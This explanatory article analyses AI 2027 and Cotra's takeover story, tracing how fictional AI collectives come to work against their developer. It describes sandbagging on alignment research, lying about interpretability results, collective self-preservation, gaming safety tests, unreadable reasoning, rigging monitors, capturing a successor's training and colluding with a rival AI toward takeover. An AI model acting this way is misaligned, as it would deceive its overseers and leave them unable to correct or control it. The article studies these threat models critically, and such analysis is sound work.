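# Misaligned AI research collectives in AI 2027 and related scenarios

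## Background: AI workforces inside one company, and how the scenarios are made

A misaligned AI research collective is a large group of copies of one AI model that does a company's AI research while pursuing goals the company never meant it to have. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, centres on such a group. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain hands most of its research to the group, which begins designing its own replacement. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, and the models Agent-1 to Agent-5 are also fictional. Real AI companies do use their own models for AI research, sometimes long before anyone outside the company can use them.

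### Models at work inside the company

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called its weights. A company that has the file can load it onto as many chips as it can afford, and each copy can work on a different task at the same time. An internal AI workforce consists of many copies that a developer runs inside the company, mainly to do AI research. In AI 2027, OpenBrain at one point runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI Futures Project rates as equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed.

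The broader practice is internal deployment, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. Some head start over the public is unavoidable, since a model has to exist before a company can sell it. Stix and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect the gap to widen. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour, so a model that can do their work may be worth more used internally than sold. A company that expects the first developer of human-level AI to capture all the gains also has a reason to keep its best model away from competitors. Their argument rests mostly on incentives. When they made it, they had little evidence beyond a few cases, such as OpenAI having GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. A year later,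 Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) wrote in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research. How much of that research the models do is disputed.

Outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on releases, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). One legal reason, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), is that the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is blurry enough for a working internal system to escape the rules entirely. AI 2027 includes a fictional version of this loophole. In the story, OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only external deployment, so the British government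 doesn't know about the models OpenBrain uses internally. It remains unaware until August 2027, when the White House gives its closest intelligence allies, including Britain, limited access to some copies of Agent-3.

A model that helps train the next model, its successor, can shape much of what that successor becomes through the code, data and grades it provides. Stix and colleagues describe how this could work. The model may read the company's code, including the code of its safety and monitoring tools. It may also write most of the successor's training code and merge it into the company's codebase without human approval, because the code arrives faster than engineers can review it. In AI 2027, older models also produce training data for newer ones and grade their behaviour, and the grades feed back into training. Stix and colleagues note that an employee could similarly tamper with a training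 run so that later generations of models stay loyal to that employee. They also acknowledge that there is no public evidence about which permissions internal models have.

Developers write down the goals they intend a model to have in a specification, or Spec, and then train the model to follow it, but they cannot directly check whether the training worked. A model is misaligned if its goals or habits differ from the ones its developer intended. It is adversarially misaligned if it is also aware of the difference and willing to work against the developer because of it. In AI 2027, Agent-3 and Agent-4 are both misaligned, but only Agent-4 is adversarially so.

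### How AI 2027 came about

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the content of AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026) that he wrote the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication.

The group wrote the scenario in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it again. This process produced the "race" ending, in which OpenBrain presses on despite signs of misalignment and the AIs eventually kill almost everyone. The group then returned to the branching point and wrote a "slowdown" ending, in which humans stay in control. The race ending follows what seemed most plausible to them, and they recommend neither branch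 as a plan.

*AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people, dozens of them experts. (The counts are approximate. AI Futures Project's *About Us* gives "more than a dozen" exercises behind the scenario and over 30 runs in all.) A tabletop exercise is a role-played simulation in which people take the parts of companies, governments and AIs; this one has 8 to 14 players and lasts four hours. Play begins in April 2027 of the story, after an American company has built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen it. The exercises can therefore inform guesses about what people would do from that point on, but they aren't evidence that the world will reach it.

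AI 2027 has five research supplements, which cover computing power, timelines, the speed of takeoff, AI goals and security. For AI goals, the team wrote out several hypotheses and used the one they found most likely in the plot. The timelines and takeoff supplements more or less followed from the story instead. Lifland told Filan that they mainly explain the team's reasoning, partly because shifting the story by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting.

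The title can also mislead readers. AI Futures Project calls 2027 its modal year at the time of publication, meaning the single most likely one, but the team's medians were later. A median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, and it can fall well after the mode when a forecaster spreads a lot of probability thinly over later decades. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI research speeds itself up, had moved to 2028 before publication, as Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and other members of the team had medians reaching into the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", which seems about right.

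### Two meanings of "a single AI"

People sometimes summarise AI 2027 as a story about a single AI that takes over. That phrase runs together two assumptions.

Unipolarity among companies is a situation in which one developer is so far ahead that no rival's model can check, match or replace its own. One of the two main variables in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, is whether a single actor dominates development or several compete. In AI 2027, the other companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain. Whether a lead of a few months amounts to unipolarity depends on how fast research is going. By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, and at that pace a rival two months behind may be very far behind in capability.

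The other assumption is that the AI workers share the same weights. OpenBrain's workforce consists of hundreds of thousands of copies of one model, and its staff come to say "Agent-4 thinks that" when they mean all of the copies together. A collective is all the copies of one model acting as a single organised group, and it may have aims that no single copy has. For example, an individual Agent-4 copy does not care about being shut down, but the Agent-4 collective works to preserve itself.

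Either assumption can hold without the other. A dominant company could staff its research with several differently trained models. Two rivals could also run the same weights, as OpenBrain and DeepCent do after the theft of Agent-2. So even if several companies are closely matched, a uniform workforce inside each of them would still be a risk.

Uniformity is dangerous because of correlated misalignment, in which many AI systems have the same or compatible wrong goals at once. This can occur at three levels.

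- Across copies: 300,000 copies of Agent-4 run on the same weights, so a wrong goal that training left in the weights is present in all of them.
- Across generations: Agent-4 begins its training as a copy of the already misaligned Agent-3 and drifts further from the Spec.
- Across developers: DeepCent builds on the stolen Agent-2 weights, so any flaw that OpenBrain left in them now sits in a rival's systems as well.

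Each level undermines a different safeguard. A developer that asks one copy to review another copy's work gains little if both have the same flaw. Using the previous model as a monitor fails if the flaw is older than both models, and using a competitor's model fails if the flaw has spread between companies. The three levels also need different evidence. Companies do run copies of a model with the same weights, though it is less clear whether shared weights lead the copies to act together. The claim that separate developers' models would end up with the same wrong goals needs much stronger evidence, unless one developer has stolen from the other.

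### What a scenario can show

Writing a story month by month forces its authors to say what happens next, which can show them that an idea doesn't work. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from the group's later work. The group wanted the United States and China in its scenario to agree on a pause before either built a superhuman programmer, but then noticed that much of the technology for verifying such a pause did not exist. They had to add a crash programme to develop it. Writing the story this way can also reveal characters who act against their own interests for no stated reason.

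Lifland told Filan that the team tried for some time to write a good outcome that would hold up even if two or three months were too short to solve alignment, but could not produce anything that seemed realistic. In the slowdown ending they published, humanity gets luckier than it should. The team's failure is some evidence that good outcomes are hard to reach from the branching point, but it also reflects the writers and their premises.

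Fitting together is a much lower bar than being likely. Every detail that an author adds to a story can only lower the probability that the whole of it comes true. Suppose the story needs five steps:

1. A developer hands most of its AI research to its own model.
2. That model is misaligned.
3. Its copies work towards the same end.
4. They pass their goals on to the successor.
5. Nobody stops them in time.

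If each of the five steps has, for illustration, an 80% chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened, the probability of all five is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. A story can therefore be more likely false than true even when every step in it is quite likely.

If the five figures were instead estimated without regard to one another, multiplying them would be a mistake, and the joint probability could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. Steps that share a cause push it towards the top of that range. For example, a hurried developer is more likely both to train a misaligned model and to miss the signs. The 33% also covers only this one chain of events, and other chains may lead to the same outcome.

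Lifland acknowledges that adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely to be right. He recalls that the specific goals AI 2027 gives its AIs had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being correct. The team chose them because the plot needed something definite. He also says that always choosing the most likely outcome for each month makes a story too smooth to be a typical future. If some upheaval has a 3% chance of occurring each month, an author who writes this way will never include one, even though the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%, assuming the months are independent. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably erred in this direction.

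A scenario's conclusion depends on some of its details and not on others. In AI 2027, the models reason in "neuralese", internal vectors that humans cannot read, instead of written text. AI Futures Project says that other developments could serve the same purpose in the plot, such as models learning to pass hidden messages in harmless-looking English. But it expects a more optimistic story if the models that first automate AI research still think in mostly honest, readable English. The conclusion therefore depends on the models' reasoning being unreadable, but not on neuralese specifically. AI 2027 explains this distinction in notes beside the text because the narrative itself does not show it.

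Vividness is another problem. AI Futures Project itself warns that people, including its own authors, judge events to be more likely when they are easy to imagine. Lifland credits Alexander's rewriting with a large part of the scenario's success, but good prose is not evidence that a forecast is accurate. Answering the charge of science fiction in an interview with Sun, Kokotajlo said that most fiction sets out to entertain or to prove a point, and AI 2027 does state predictive accuracy as its goal. Still, it is unclear whether scenarios make people better forecasters. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, reports that in experiments they improve accuracy only in some circumstances.

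Planners have long used scenarios to decide what to prepare for. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, advises governments to treat AI forecasts the way defence planners treat a war over Taiwan, as something to prepare for even if its probability is low. Planners usually write several deliberately different futures. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British Government Office for Science, has five, built from six major uncertainties. AI 2027 has two endings, but they branch from a single storyline in which OpenBrain leads throughout and Agent-4 is misaligned.

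## How Agent-4 gains control of its successor's training in AI 2027

In AI 2027, OpenBrain starts using Agent-4 in September 2027. By November, Agent-4 has designed its own replacement, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. The argument for this outcome can be divided into nine steps. AI Futures Project gives reasons for them, mostly in footnotes and boxes beside the story, and often acknowledges there how a step could go differently. AI 2027 describes models as wanting, planning and lying, and says that readers who dislike such verbs can read them as "behaves as if".

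### Step 1: OpenBrain hands its research to copies of one model

AI 2027 tracks automation with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier excludes growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of AI progress and continues at its usual pace in the story. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up overall AI progress only about fivefold.

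The multiplier also stays far below the size of the workforce. In March 2027 the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 raise it only to 4, because extra programming brings diminishing returns and Agent-3 lacks research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. Agent-4 has that judgement, and each copy is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, equivalent to the labour of 15 million researchers. The multiplier is still only about 50, because the copies have to wait for chips to run their experiments. AI 2027 therefore already assumes that waiting for experiments greatly reduces what AI labour can achieve, and anyone who objects that experiments will hold research back is arguing that the reduction should be larger.

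In AI 2027, OpenBrain's human staff matter less and less to its research. In June 2027, the research would slow by half without them. By September, they can barely follow what Agent-4 is doing.

AI Futures Project's *Summary* attaches a multiplier of 250 to the level of ability that the AIs reach in November, when Agent-5 arrives.

| Model | In use from | Copies | Progress multiplier | Alignment |
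|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Thousands | 3 | Mostly aligned, but repeats the company's line |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 200,000 | 4, rising to 25 by August | Misaligned, but not working against OpenBrain |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 300,000 | About 50 | Adversarially misaligned |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | 400,000 | About 250 | Aligned to Agent-4 |

AI 2027 describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. In the scenario, AIs progress during 2027 from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. AI 2027 treats a pace five times faster or slower as plausible, so this progress could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

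### Step 2: Training rewards success more than honesty

OpenBrain tries to make its models honest, but it puts far more effort into making them good at their work. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), the research supplement on what Agent-3 might want, assumes that about 95% of research effort and computing power for experiments goes into raising the models' scores on tasks. Software, including other AIs, does nearly all the scoring. It can catch a wrong answer to a maths problem, but when work is harder to check, it can judge only whether a claim looks honest. A model that always told the truth would sometimes score worse than one that told a convenient half-truth, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scores better.

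Before its honesty training, Agent-3 sometimes invents data. These incidents then become rarer, but OpenBrain's staff can't tell from this whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying.

The AI Futures Project offers a more detailed guess about what happens inside the models. After learning to predict internet text, a model can imitate almost any author. Alignment training then successfully fixes it in one character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. OpenBrain later trains the model to carry out long tasks by itself, which distorts that character. The model comes to treat a convenient turn of phrase as honest, and lying as acceptable when a task requires it. Its reasons for gathering information and resources also change. At first it does so to be a better assistant, but working out that justification every time uses computation and occasionally gets in the way. Training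 gradually removes this step, and the model then pursues information and resources for their own sake.

AI 2027 describes Agent-2 as mostly aligned, though large organisations made up of its copies don't work very well. Agent-3 is honest only about things its training could verify, but it hasn't thought much about its long-term goals and, like many employees, just does its job. The Agent-3 copies try to some extent to align Agent-4 to the Spec. They fail for much the same reasons that OpenBrain's staff failed with Agent-3. They can't tell success from failure, and those in charge won't give up enough performance for safety.

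Agent-4 then goes through much more training, and by the end the assistant's character is unrecognisable. It is left with a jumble of drives to do AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. In the story, Agent-4 cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about insects' preferences. According to a footnote, a real Agent-4 might well care about people to some extent.

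The supplement covers a much wider range of possible goals than the story. Kokotajlo sets out six hypotheses about Agent-3, with objections to each.

- **The written Spec.** It may feature prominently in training, but the scoring can still reward behaviour that breaks it.
- **The developers' intentions.** A capable model would understand them without necessarily adopting them, and hundreds of employees don't all intend the same thing.
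- **An unintended version of either.** Some parts stick and others don't, or the model settles on a convenient reading. The objection is that a misaligned model may not think about its goals in terms of the Spec at all.
- **Reward itself.** A model that aims at anything else will sometimes score lower than one that aims only at scoring, so training should favour the second. Yet people and organisations rarely turn out this way.
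- **Proxies and instrumental goals.** These are aims that went along with high scores in training, such as knowledge or power. But following the Spec would often have gone along with high scores too, so why wouldn't the model learn that instead?
- **Something else.** Most conceivable goals belong here, though it is hard to tell a convincing story for any particular one.

Kokotajlo illustrates how training could lead Agent-3 to read the Spec in a way that is convenient for OpenBrain. In his example, the Spec tells Agent-3 to act in humanity's best interests, and Agent-3 concludes that humanity would be better off with a slower transition to superintelligence. If it stopped work and complained, OpenBrain would probably treat this as a bug and carry on training. Even thinking about the issue would take time away from its tasks. Training therefore favours a model that believes what suits the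 company.

A model could also combine several of these goals, either weighing them against each other all the time or following different ones in different situations. Kokotajlo says the team is "extremely uncertain" about all this. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes the version the team chose for the plot as instrumental goals that the AIs come to hold for their own sake.

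The remaining steps require only a goal that OpenBrain would remove if it could see it, and that reaches far enough into the future to make a successor worth influencing. If training had instilled the Spec or the developers' intentions, those steps would not follow. A model that wanted only a high score on its current task might also take no interest in its successor. The word "goals" may bias the question. In a comment under *What goals will AIs have*, the forum version of the supplement, the post's author wondered whether "traits", "principles" or "virtues" would have been better, and noted that the hypothesis about instrumental goals, as written, assumes a model that chooses actions for their consequences. A model with only bad habits would still be misaligned, but it would resemble Agent-3 more than Agent-4.

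### Step 3: The collective protects itself although single copies do not

OpenBrain starts and stops copies of Agent-4 all day as part of ordinary research. A copy that resisted would only get in the way, so training doesn't produce copies that care about being shut down. The AI Futures Project nevertheless gives the collective, and medium-sized groups within it, a drive to survive and expand, comparing it to companies, bureaucracies and charities. These tend to protect themselves because survival helps an organisation achieve its other goals, and because organisations that neglect it tend to lose out to others.

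The first reason applies readily to Agent-4. The second requires competitors, and OpenBrain has only one Agent-4 collective. Competition might still arise in training, where OpenBrain scores giant virtual corporations of Agent-4 copies on long projects. A team that obtained more chips would probably score higher. AI 2027 lists "gain power" among the drives that training strengthens, in the fairly mundane sense of being able to achieve more kinds of goals, for example by securing extra chips.

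The copies also share a memory. Kokotajlo describes a large database where copies of Agent-3 store neuralese vectors for other copies to look up, so that millions of them could exchange complex thoughts that people can't read. Agent-4 has this kind of long-term memory too. Its copies think so fast that the collective lives through about a decade of its own history in two months, and AI 2027 predicts that ideas will spread and change within it over that time.

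AI 2027 treats this crowd as a single character, arguing that it has far fewer internal factions than any human organisation. Kokotajlo counted similarly on the 80,000 Hours podcast, saying that a few companies running a million copies each of their smartest AIs would amount to "basically 10 minds". The decade of history weakens this argument a little, because human groups that spend ten years developing their own ideas often split, and groups of copies could build up different memories even with identical weights.

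### Step 4: Agent-4 holds back on research that threatens it

Most of the time Agent-4 does what OpenBrain asks. Training has given it a strong urge to get on with tasks, and if it stopped being useful, the staff would notice and retrain it. But it "sandbags", or deliberately underperforms, on the small part of alignment research that might succeed or expose it, and on any capabilities research that would lead OpenBrain to replace it. It also lies about its results in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. According to AI Futures Project, OpenBrain's researchers suspect that it lies because the finished research could reveal its misalignment.

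OpenBrain wants Agent-4 to design Agent-5 and align it to the Spec. Agent-4 instead intends to align Agent-5 to itself while making it look aligned to the Spec. It can do much of this work openly, because research into giving a model one set of goals looks much like research into giving it another. The AI Futures Project adds that Agent-4, unlike people, could build copies of itself into the new system.

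Agent-4 stays in its datacentre, unlike the AIs in many older takeover stories, which break out. As long as it looks aligned, OpenBrain will keep giving it more responsibility, whereas someone would eventually notice an escape. A footnote lists reasons why a real system might still try to leave: aligning a successor could turn out to be too hard, getting caught might have few consequences if a hurried company made only weak fixes to the copies it still had, and escaped copies could act quickly, without waiting for human approval.

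AI 2027 also leaves open how much sabotage the plan would require. Agent-4 sandbags and lies in the story, but AI 2027 suggests a real system might not need to do much of either. This makes the plan more worrying, since a system that interferes less leaves less evidence.

### Step 5: OpenBrain finds circumstantial evidence

OpenBrain assigns Agent-3 to test Agent-4. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks. Noise normally makes a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 was deliberately doing poorly and the noise interfered. OpenBrain also uses probes to detect internal activity associated with things like deception. The probes go off often, sometimes while Agent-4 is working on something unrelated.

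The safety team has made some models misaligned on purpose to test whether OpenBrain's methods would catch and correct them, and the methods fail. A misaligned Agent-4 could therefore get through training and testing unnoticed. Together with the other findings this looks bad, but none of it proves that Agent-4 is misaligned. The probes have a history of false alarms, and Agent-4 has to think about deception when it does alignment research.

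The other checks are weak. Staff have set up tests that tempt a misaligned model to misbehave, but these are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's real work, so Agent-4 recognises them and behaves well. Agent-3 also puts little thought into giving people an accurate picture. AI 2027 calculates that if OpenBrain used 1% of its computing power on a monitor that needs a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4, it could check only a tenth of Agent-4's processing.

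This part of the story may overstate OpenBrain's chances of catching Agent-4. AI 2027 calls it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4, given its skill at AI research. It also expresses uncertainty about how hard a real company would look.

Whether Agent-4 can gain control of its successor's training depends heavily on whether anyone can read its thoughts. Language models in 2025 did their longer reasoning by writing text and reading it back, one small chunk, or token, at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, of information. The internal vector behind a token contains thousands of numbers. Neuralese feeds that vector back into the model instead of the token, which could pass on over 1,000 times as much information. In AI 2027, OpenBrain introduces neuralese with Agent-3, and Agent-4's version is so alien that even Agent-3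 can't follow it.

When AI 2027 was published, its authors knew of no leading company that used neuralese in its best models. AI 2027 attributes this to inefficient training. A model that learns from ordinary text can practise predicting many tokens at once, but with neuralese it has to go through them one by one. AI 2027 forecasts that by April 2027 the benefits of neuralese will look much better relative to this inefficiency.

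AI Futures Project concedes that the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned in readable, mostly faithful English. This is probably its biggest concession, since it affects most of the later steps as well as this one. Agent-4 would struggle to coordinate its copies, hold back results or plan for Agent-5 if people could read its reasoning.

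### Step 6: The committee votes 6 to 4 to continue

The safety team wants OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4, bring back Agent-3, and have it design a system that is easier to understand, even if less capable. In October someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Amid the outcry, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials to help run OpenBrain.

The committee hears that Agent-4 may be misaligned, but also that the evidence is inconclusive, the whole project depends on Agent-4, and DeepCent is only two months behind. The CEO suggests a compromise with extra safety training and better monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed. The committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain adjusts the Spec and does a little retraining, after which the warning signs disappear but Agent-4 remains misaligned.

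Fear of China is the main reason for the vote, but not the only one. The AI Futures Project points out that the people voting would themselves lose a lot of power if they slowed the research down.

OpenBrain's lead leaves the committee without an equally capable model from another developer to check Agent-4's work. DeepCent is close enough behind to frighten the committee, but it is very unlikely to lend OpenBrain a model. The other American companies are further back, and in July they release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January. They lobby for regulation to slow OpenBrain down but fail because the President already supports OpenBrain. The lack of a comparable model would be less of a problem in the group's 2026 rewrite, which has several closely matched companies.

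The vote is 6 to 4, and the slowdown ending begins when two members change their minds and reverse the result. Lifland told AXRP that the team included a second ending partly because a single one might have made them look more confident than they were.

### Step 7: Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4

Agent-4 now has to give specific goals to a system more capable than itself, a version of the problem that OpenBrain failed to solve. At first it knows little more than people do about how to do this, but it has far more labour. Its 300,000 copies now work at 60 times human speed, so each does five years of work in a month. OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers with access to the project, and copies of Agent-3 whose judgement they can't rely on.

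In AI 2027, Agent-4 concentrates on interpretability because it takes a lot of thought but relatively little computing power, which suits a workforce short of chips, and because people find it difficult to follow. Agent-4 starts by developing theories of how tiny neural networks operate, then finds the methods that still work on larger networks and applies them to itself. Eventually it understands its own tangled circuits well enough to replace much of them with orderly code, which produces Agent-5.

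Agent-5 is also much more capable. Ordinary training improves a network through many small changes, so it can get stuck on a mediocre design that only a big change would improve. A designer who understands the network can make that change. AI 2027 gives arithmetic as an example. Language models are far worse at it than a pocket calculator, but someone who understood how they work could build a calculator into them.

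Agent-4 still has to decide what goals to give Agent-5. Agent-4's own drives conflict, and it can't tell which are its real goals and which are mere urges. It puts off most of this question and gives Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is to gather power and resources and remove threats, so that the Agent-4 collective can flourish in whatever way it eventually chooses. Agent-5 has no attachment to the Spec. AI 2027 compares Agent-4 to an adult who has lost the faith they grew up in, and Agent-5 to that person's child, who never had it.

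This shortcut saves Agent-4 from spelling out its own values. But Agent-4 must still get a smarter system to care reliably about the interests of a less capable one, which is close to what OpenBrain wanted from Agent-4. AI 2027 calls the task difficult but says that Agent-4 is up to it, mainly because of the amount of labour available and Agent-4's skill at AI research. Whether a real model could or would do the same is disputed. AI 2027 also concedes that forecasting at this stage is like predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

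Weaker AIs flag some of Agent-4's lies. When staff ask about its research, Agent-4 says the work is too complicated for people to understand, which is sometimes true. The safety team writes more urgent memos, which the company also ignores.

### Step 8: The monitors fail, and Agent-5 wins the government's trust

In November OpenBrain uses Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 to monitor Agent-5. Agent-2 and Agent-3 are far outmatched, and Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring because Agent-3 and Agent-4 cost more to run than Agent-5, and OpenBrain is reluctant to pay more for a less capable model. OpenBrain could in principle build a better monitor by improving Agent-3 with the methods that produced Agent-5. But Agent-3 doesn't understand those methods, and if Agent-4 or Agent-5 applied them, the monitor would not be independent.

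People can still read all the code, but they can't understand it. Agent-5 has also designed much of the monitoring system, so it has arranged the reassuring evidence that the Oversight Committee sees.

The committee is easily persuaded to grant Agent-5 more autonomy. It decided a month earlier that things were probably fine, nothing terrible has happened since, and Agent-5 is offering to help win the race with China. China, now three months behind, offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the President turns them down. Within a few months, Agent-5 is a trusted adviser to most senior officials.

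AI 2027 deliberately doesn't give Agent-5 the power to talk anyone into anything. AI Futures Project thinks the story would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist, because many important people already believe what Agent-5 is telling them. This seems right and makes the step easier to accept, but it also makes the step depend heavily on the vote having gone the way it did.

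Agent-5 doesn't attempt a coup because people could probably still switch it off in December 2027 if they tried, and waiting a few years would sacrifice almost nothing compared with the risk of losing everything. AI 2027 describes that month as probably the last in which humanity had any plausible chance of keeping control.

### Step 9: Agent-5 strikes a bargain with DeepCent's AI

By early 2028, DeepCent has its own mildly superhuman model, DeepCent-2. DeepCent-2 works out what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same in Agent-5's position. It is also misaligned, but its goals differ somewhat from Agent-5's, so the two aren't natural allies. They negotiate and agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

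The story only requires the two developers' AIs to have goals compatible enough for a deal, not the same wrong goals. The theft of Agent-2 explains little of DeepCent-2's misalignment, since AI 2027 describes Agent-2 as mostly aligned. DeepCent-2 presumably becomes misaligned in its own training, under pressures like those at OpenBrain.

The two AIs also need a way to hold each other to the deal. *AI 2027* suggests that they could jointly design a new AI that is committed to the agreement, then gradually replace themselves with it. If one side cheated when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight the new AI in 30% of its own infrastructure as well as its whole adversary. Neither side would have to trust the other, but each would still have to check that the replacement was really happening, which *AI 2027* expects to be tricky. The plan also works only if AIs can reliably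 give a new system the goals they choose, as Agent-4 does with Agent-5.

In 2029 the two governments adopt the new AI, Consensus-1, as part of a peace treaty. It serves the two misaligned AIs, though the governments believe its purpose is to help both countries flourish. Robots and factories spread across the world, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Lifland told AXRP that the team chose this method to give a specific example, and that it regards the outcome as overdetermined once misaligned AIs are running everything.

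## The same step in other scenarios and in tabletop exercises

Agent-4's capture of Agent-5's training is one of several ways writers have imagined AI workers escaping a developer's control. The AI Futures Project encourages alternative scenarios by offering $2,500 for a high-quality one, and it names three earlier works that would have qualified, including Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell another story, about an AI called Sable, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The story in Ajeya Cotra's 2022 report, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, is the most useful comparison here because it reaches an AI takeover without any successor AI.

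### Cotra's Alex takes over without a successor

In Cotra's story, a company called Magma trains one model, Alex, to do scientific research at a computer. Alex first learns to predict data and imitate people. Magma then gives it a huge range of tasks, from maths puzzles to business advice, and rewards it based on human judgements and automatic scores. Once Alex has passed its safety tests, Magma puts hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies to work.

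When the human judges are wrong about something and Alex knows it, an honest answer earns less reward than the answer they expect. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward by keeping quiet. Alex also understands its own training very well, because Magma wants it to do AI research, which requires the same knowledge. Training therefore pushes Alex towards what Cotra calls "playing the training game", which means looking as good as possible to the judges and ignoring their wishes whenever that earns more reward. Better judges don't remove the incentive, because honesty can at best earn as much as this strategy, and only if training never includes a case where Alex can see that deception would earn more.

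While Alex is confined to the lab, this does about as much harm as employees flattering their bosses. After its release, copies of Alex design chips, improve AI software and earn money that Magma spends on more hardware, all of which increases their number or ability. Magma's staff soon understand events in the datacentre about as well as someone from 1700 would understand a sped-up film of the next three centuries. They can still reward crude results such as rising profits, but they can't follow the decisions behind them. Eventually the copies have a good enough chance of seizing control of their rewards that trying becomes the better option.

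To illustrate that bet with made-up numbers, suppose Alex earns 80 points by carrying on as usual, 100 if it takes control, and 0 if it tries and fails. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it is worth 100p points on average, which beats carrying on once p exceeds 80%. If Magma punishes failed attempts with −100 points, an attempt is worth 100p − 100(1 − p), and the threshold rises to 90%. Punishment makes Alex wait longer but not give up, because its chances keep improving as the copies become more capable. Cotra similarly argues that if Magma catches an early attempt and simply trains against it, Alex may learn to be more patient, much as OpenBrain's light retraining of Agent-4 removes the warning signs but leaves the misalignment.

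Cotra's argument doesn't depend on Alex wanting reward. Cotra thinks Alex could come out of training with a mix of other motives, just as evolution left people wanting companionship and money instead of maximum reproduction. Whatever the copies want, they would probably get more of it if people could no longer retrain or delete them. This is a weaker assumption than the one in AI 2027, since copies with somewhat different aims could all share that interest. But they would still have to act on it together, which is harder than sharing it, and Cotra mostly treats the copies as a single "civilization" that can.

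The copies gain influence over later training by researching how to improve themselves and, at the end, by controlling the rewards. Magma trains Alex in one giant run and then keeps training the same model on the results of its copies' work, so Alex never has to instil its goals in a separate, smarter system, which is the hardest part of Agent-4's plan. A takeover story therefore doesn't require an AI to capture its successor, although AI 2027's plot would fail if Agent-4 could not align Agent-5. But Cotra's version may only postpone the difficulty, because an Alex that has rebuilt itself many times might no longer have the original's goals.

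Cotra argues that takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

- Companies race to build the most powerful models they can, without pausing at a safe level.
- The training method she describes is enough to produce models that can advance science by themselves.
- Companies take only basic precautions against a takeover, although they work hard on everyday safety.

She uses the first and third to show what happens if nobody makes a special effort and where someone could intervene, not as forecasts. Magma could stop before its models were powerful enough to defeat humanity. It could give feedback on Alex's internal computation as well as its behaviour, or develop methods that let human supervision keep up with the model. The best time to act is before release, when engineers can still easily shut Alex down or return to an older version.

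Cotra calls the exact story very unlikely. She expected slower progress, with more specialised models and the most advanced systems learning from their predecessors' years of work. In that world, what one generation passes to the next would matter again, and so would the possibility of capture. When Wiblin interviewed Cotra in October 2025, AI companies were saying they would redirect resources to alignment and security as AI sped up its own development, but none had committed a particular share of its AI labour. Under such a plan, models would do more of the work that Agent-4 sabotages.

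### Scenarios with different goals or no takeover

A reader of AI 2027 wrote a variant, AI 202x, that keeps the capture but gives the AI different goals. Its main AI, Angel-3, wants to help humanity but objects to its owners' plan to use it to replace people or make them dependent. Much like Agent-4, Angel-3 solves interpretability, gives people a fake version of the resulting tools, and builds Angel-5 to serve its own ideals. Angel-5 makes a deal with DeepCent's AI, and the AIs take over. Almost everyone survives. The AIs teach people, relieve them of bureaucracy and protect them from one another, but won't do all their work for them.

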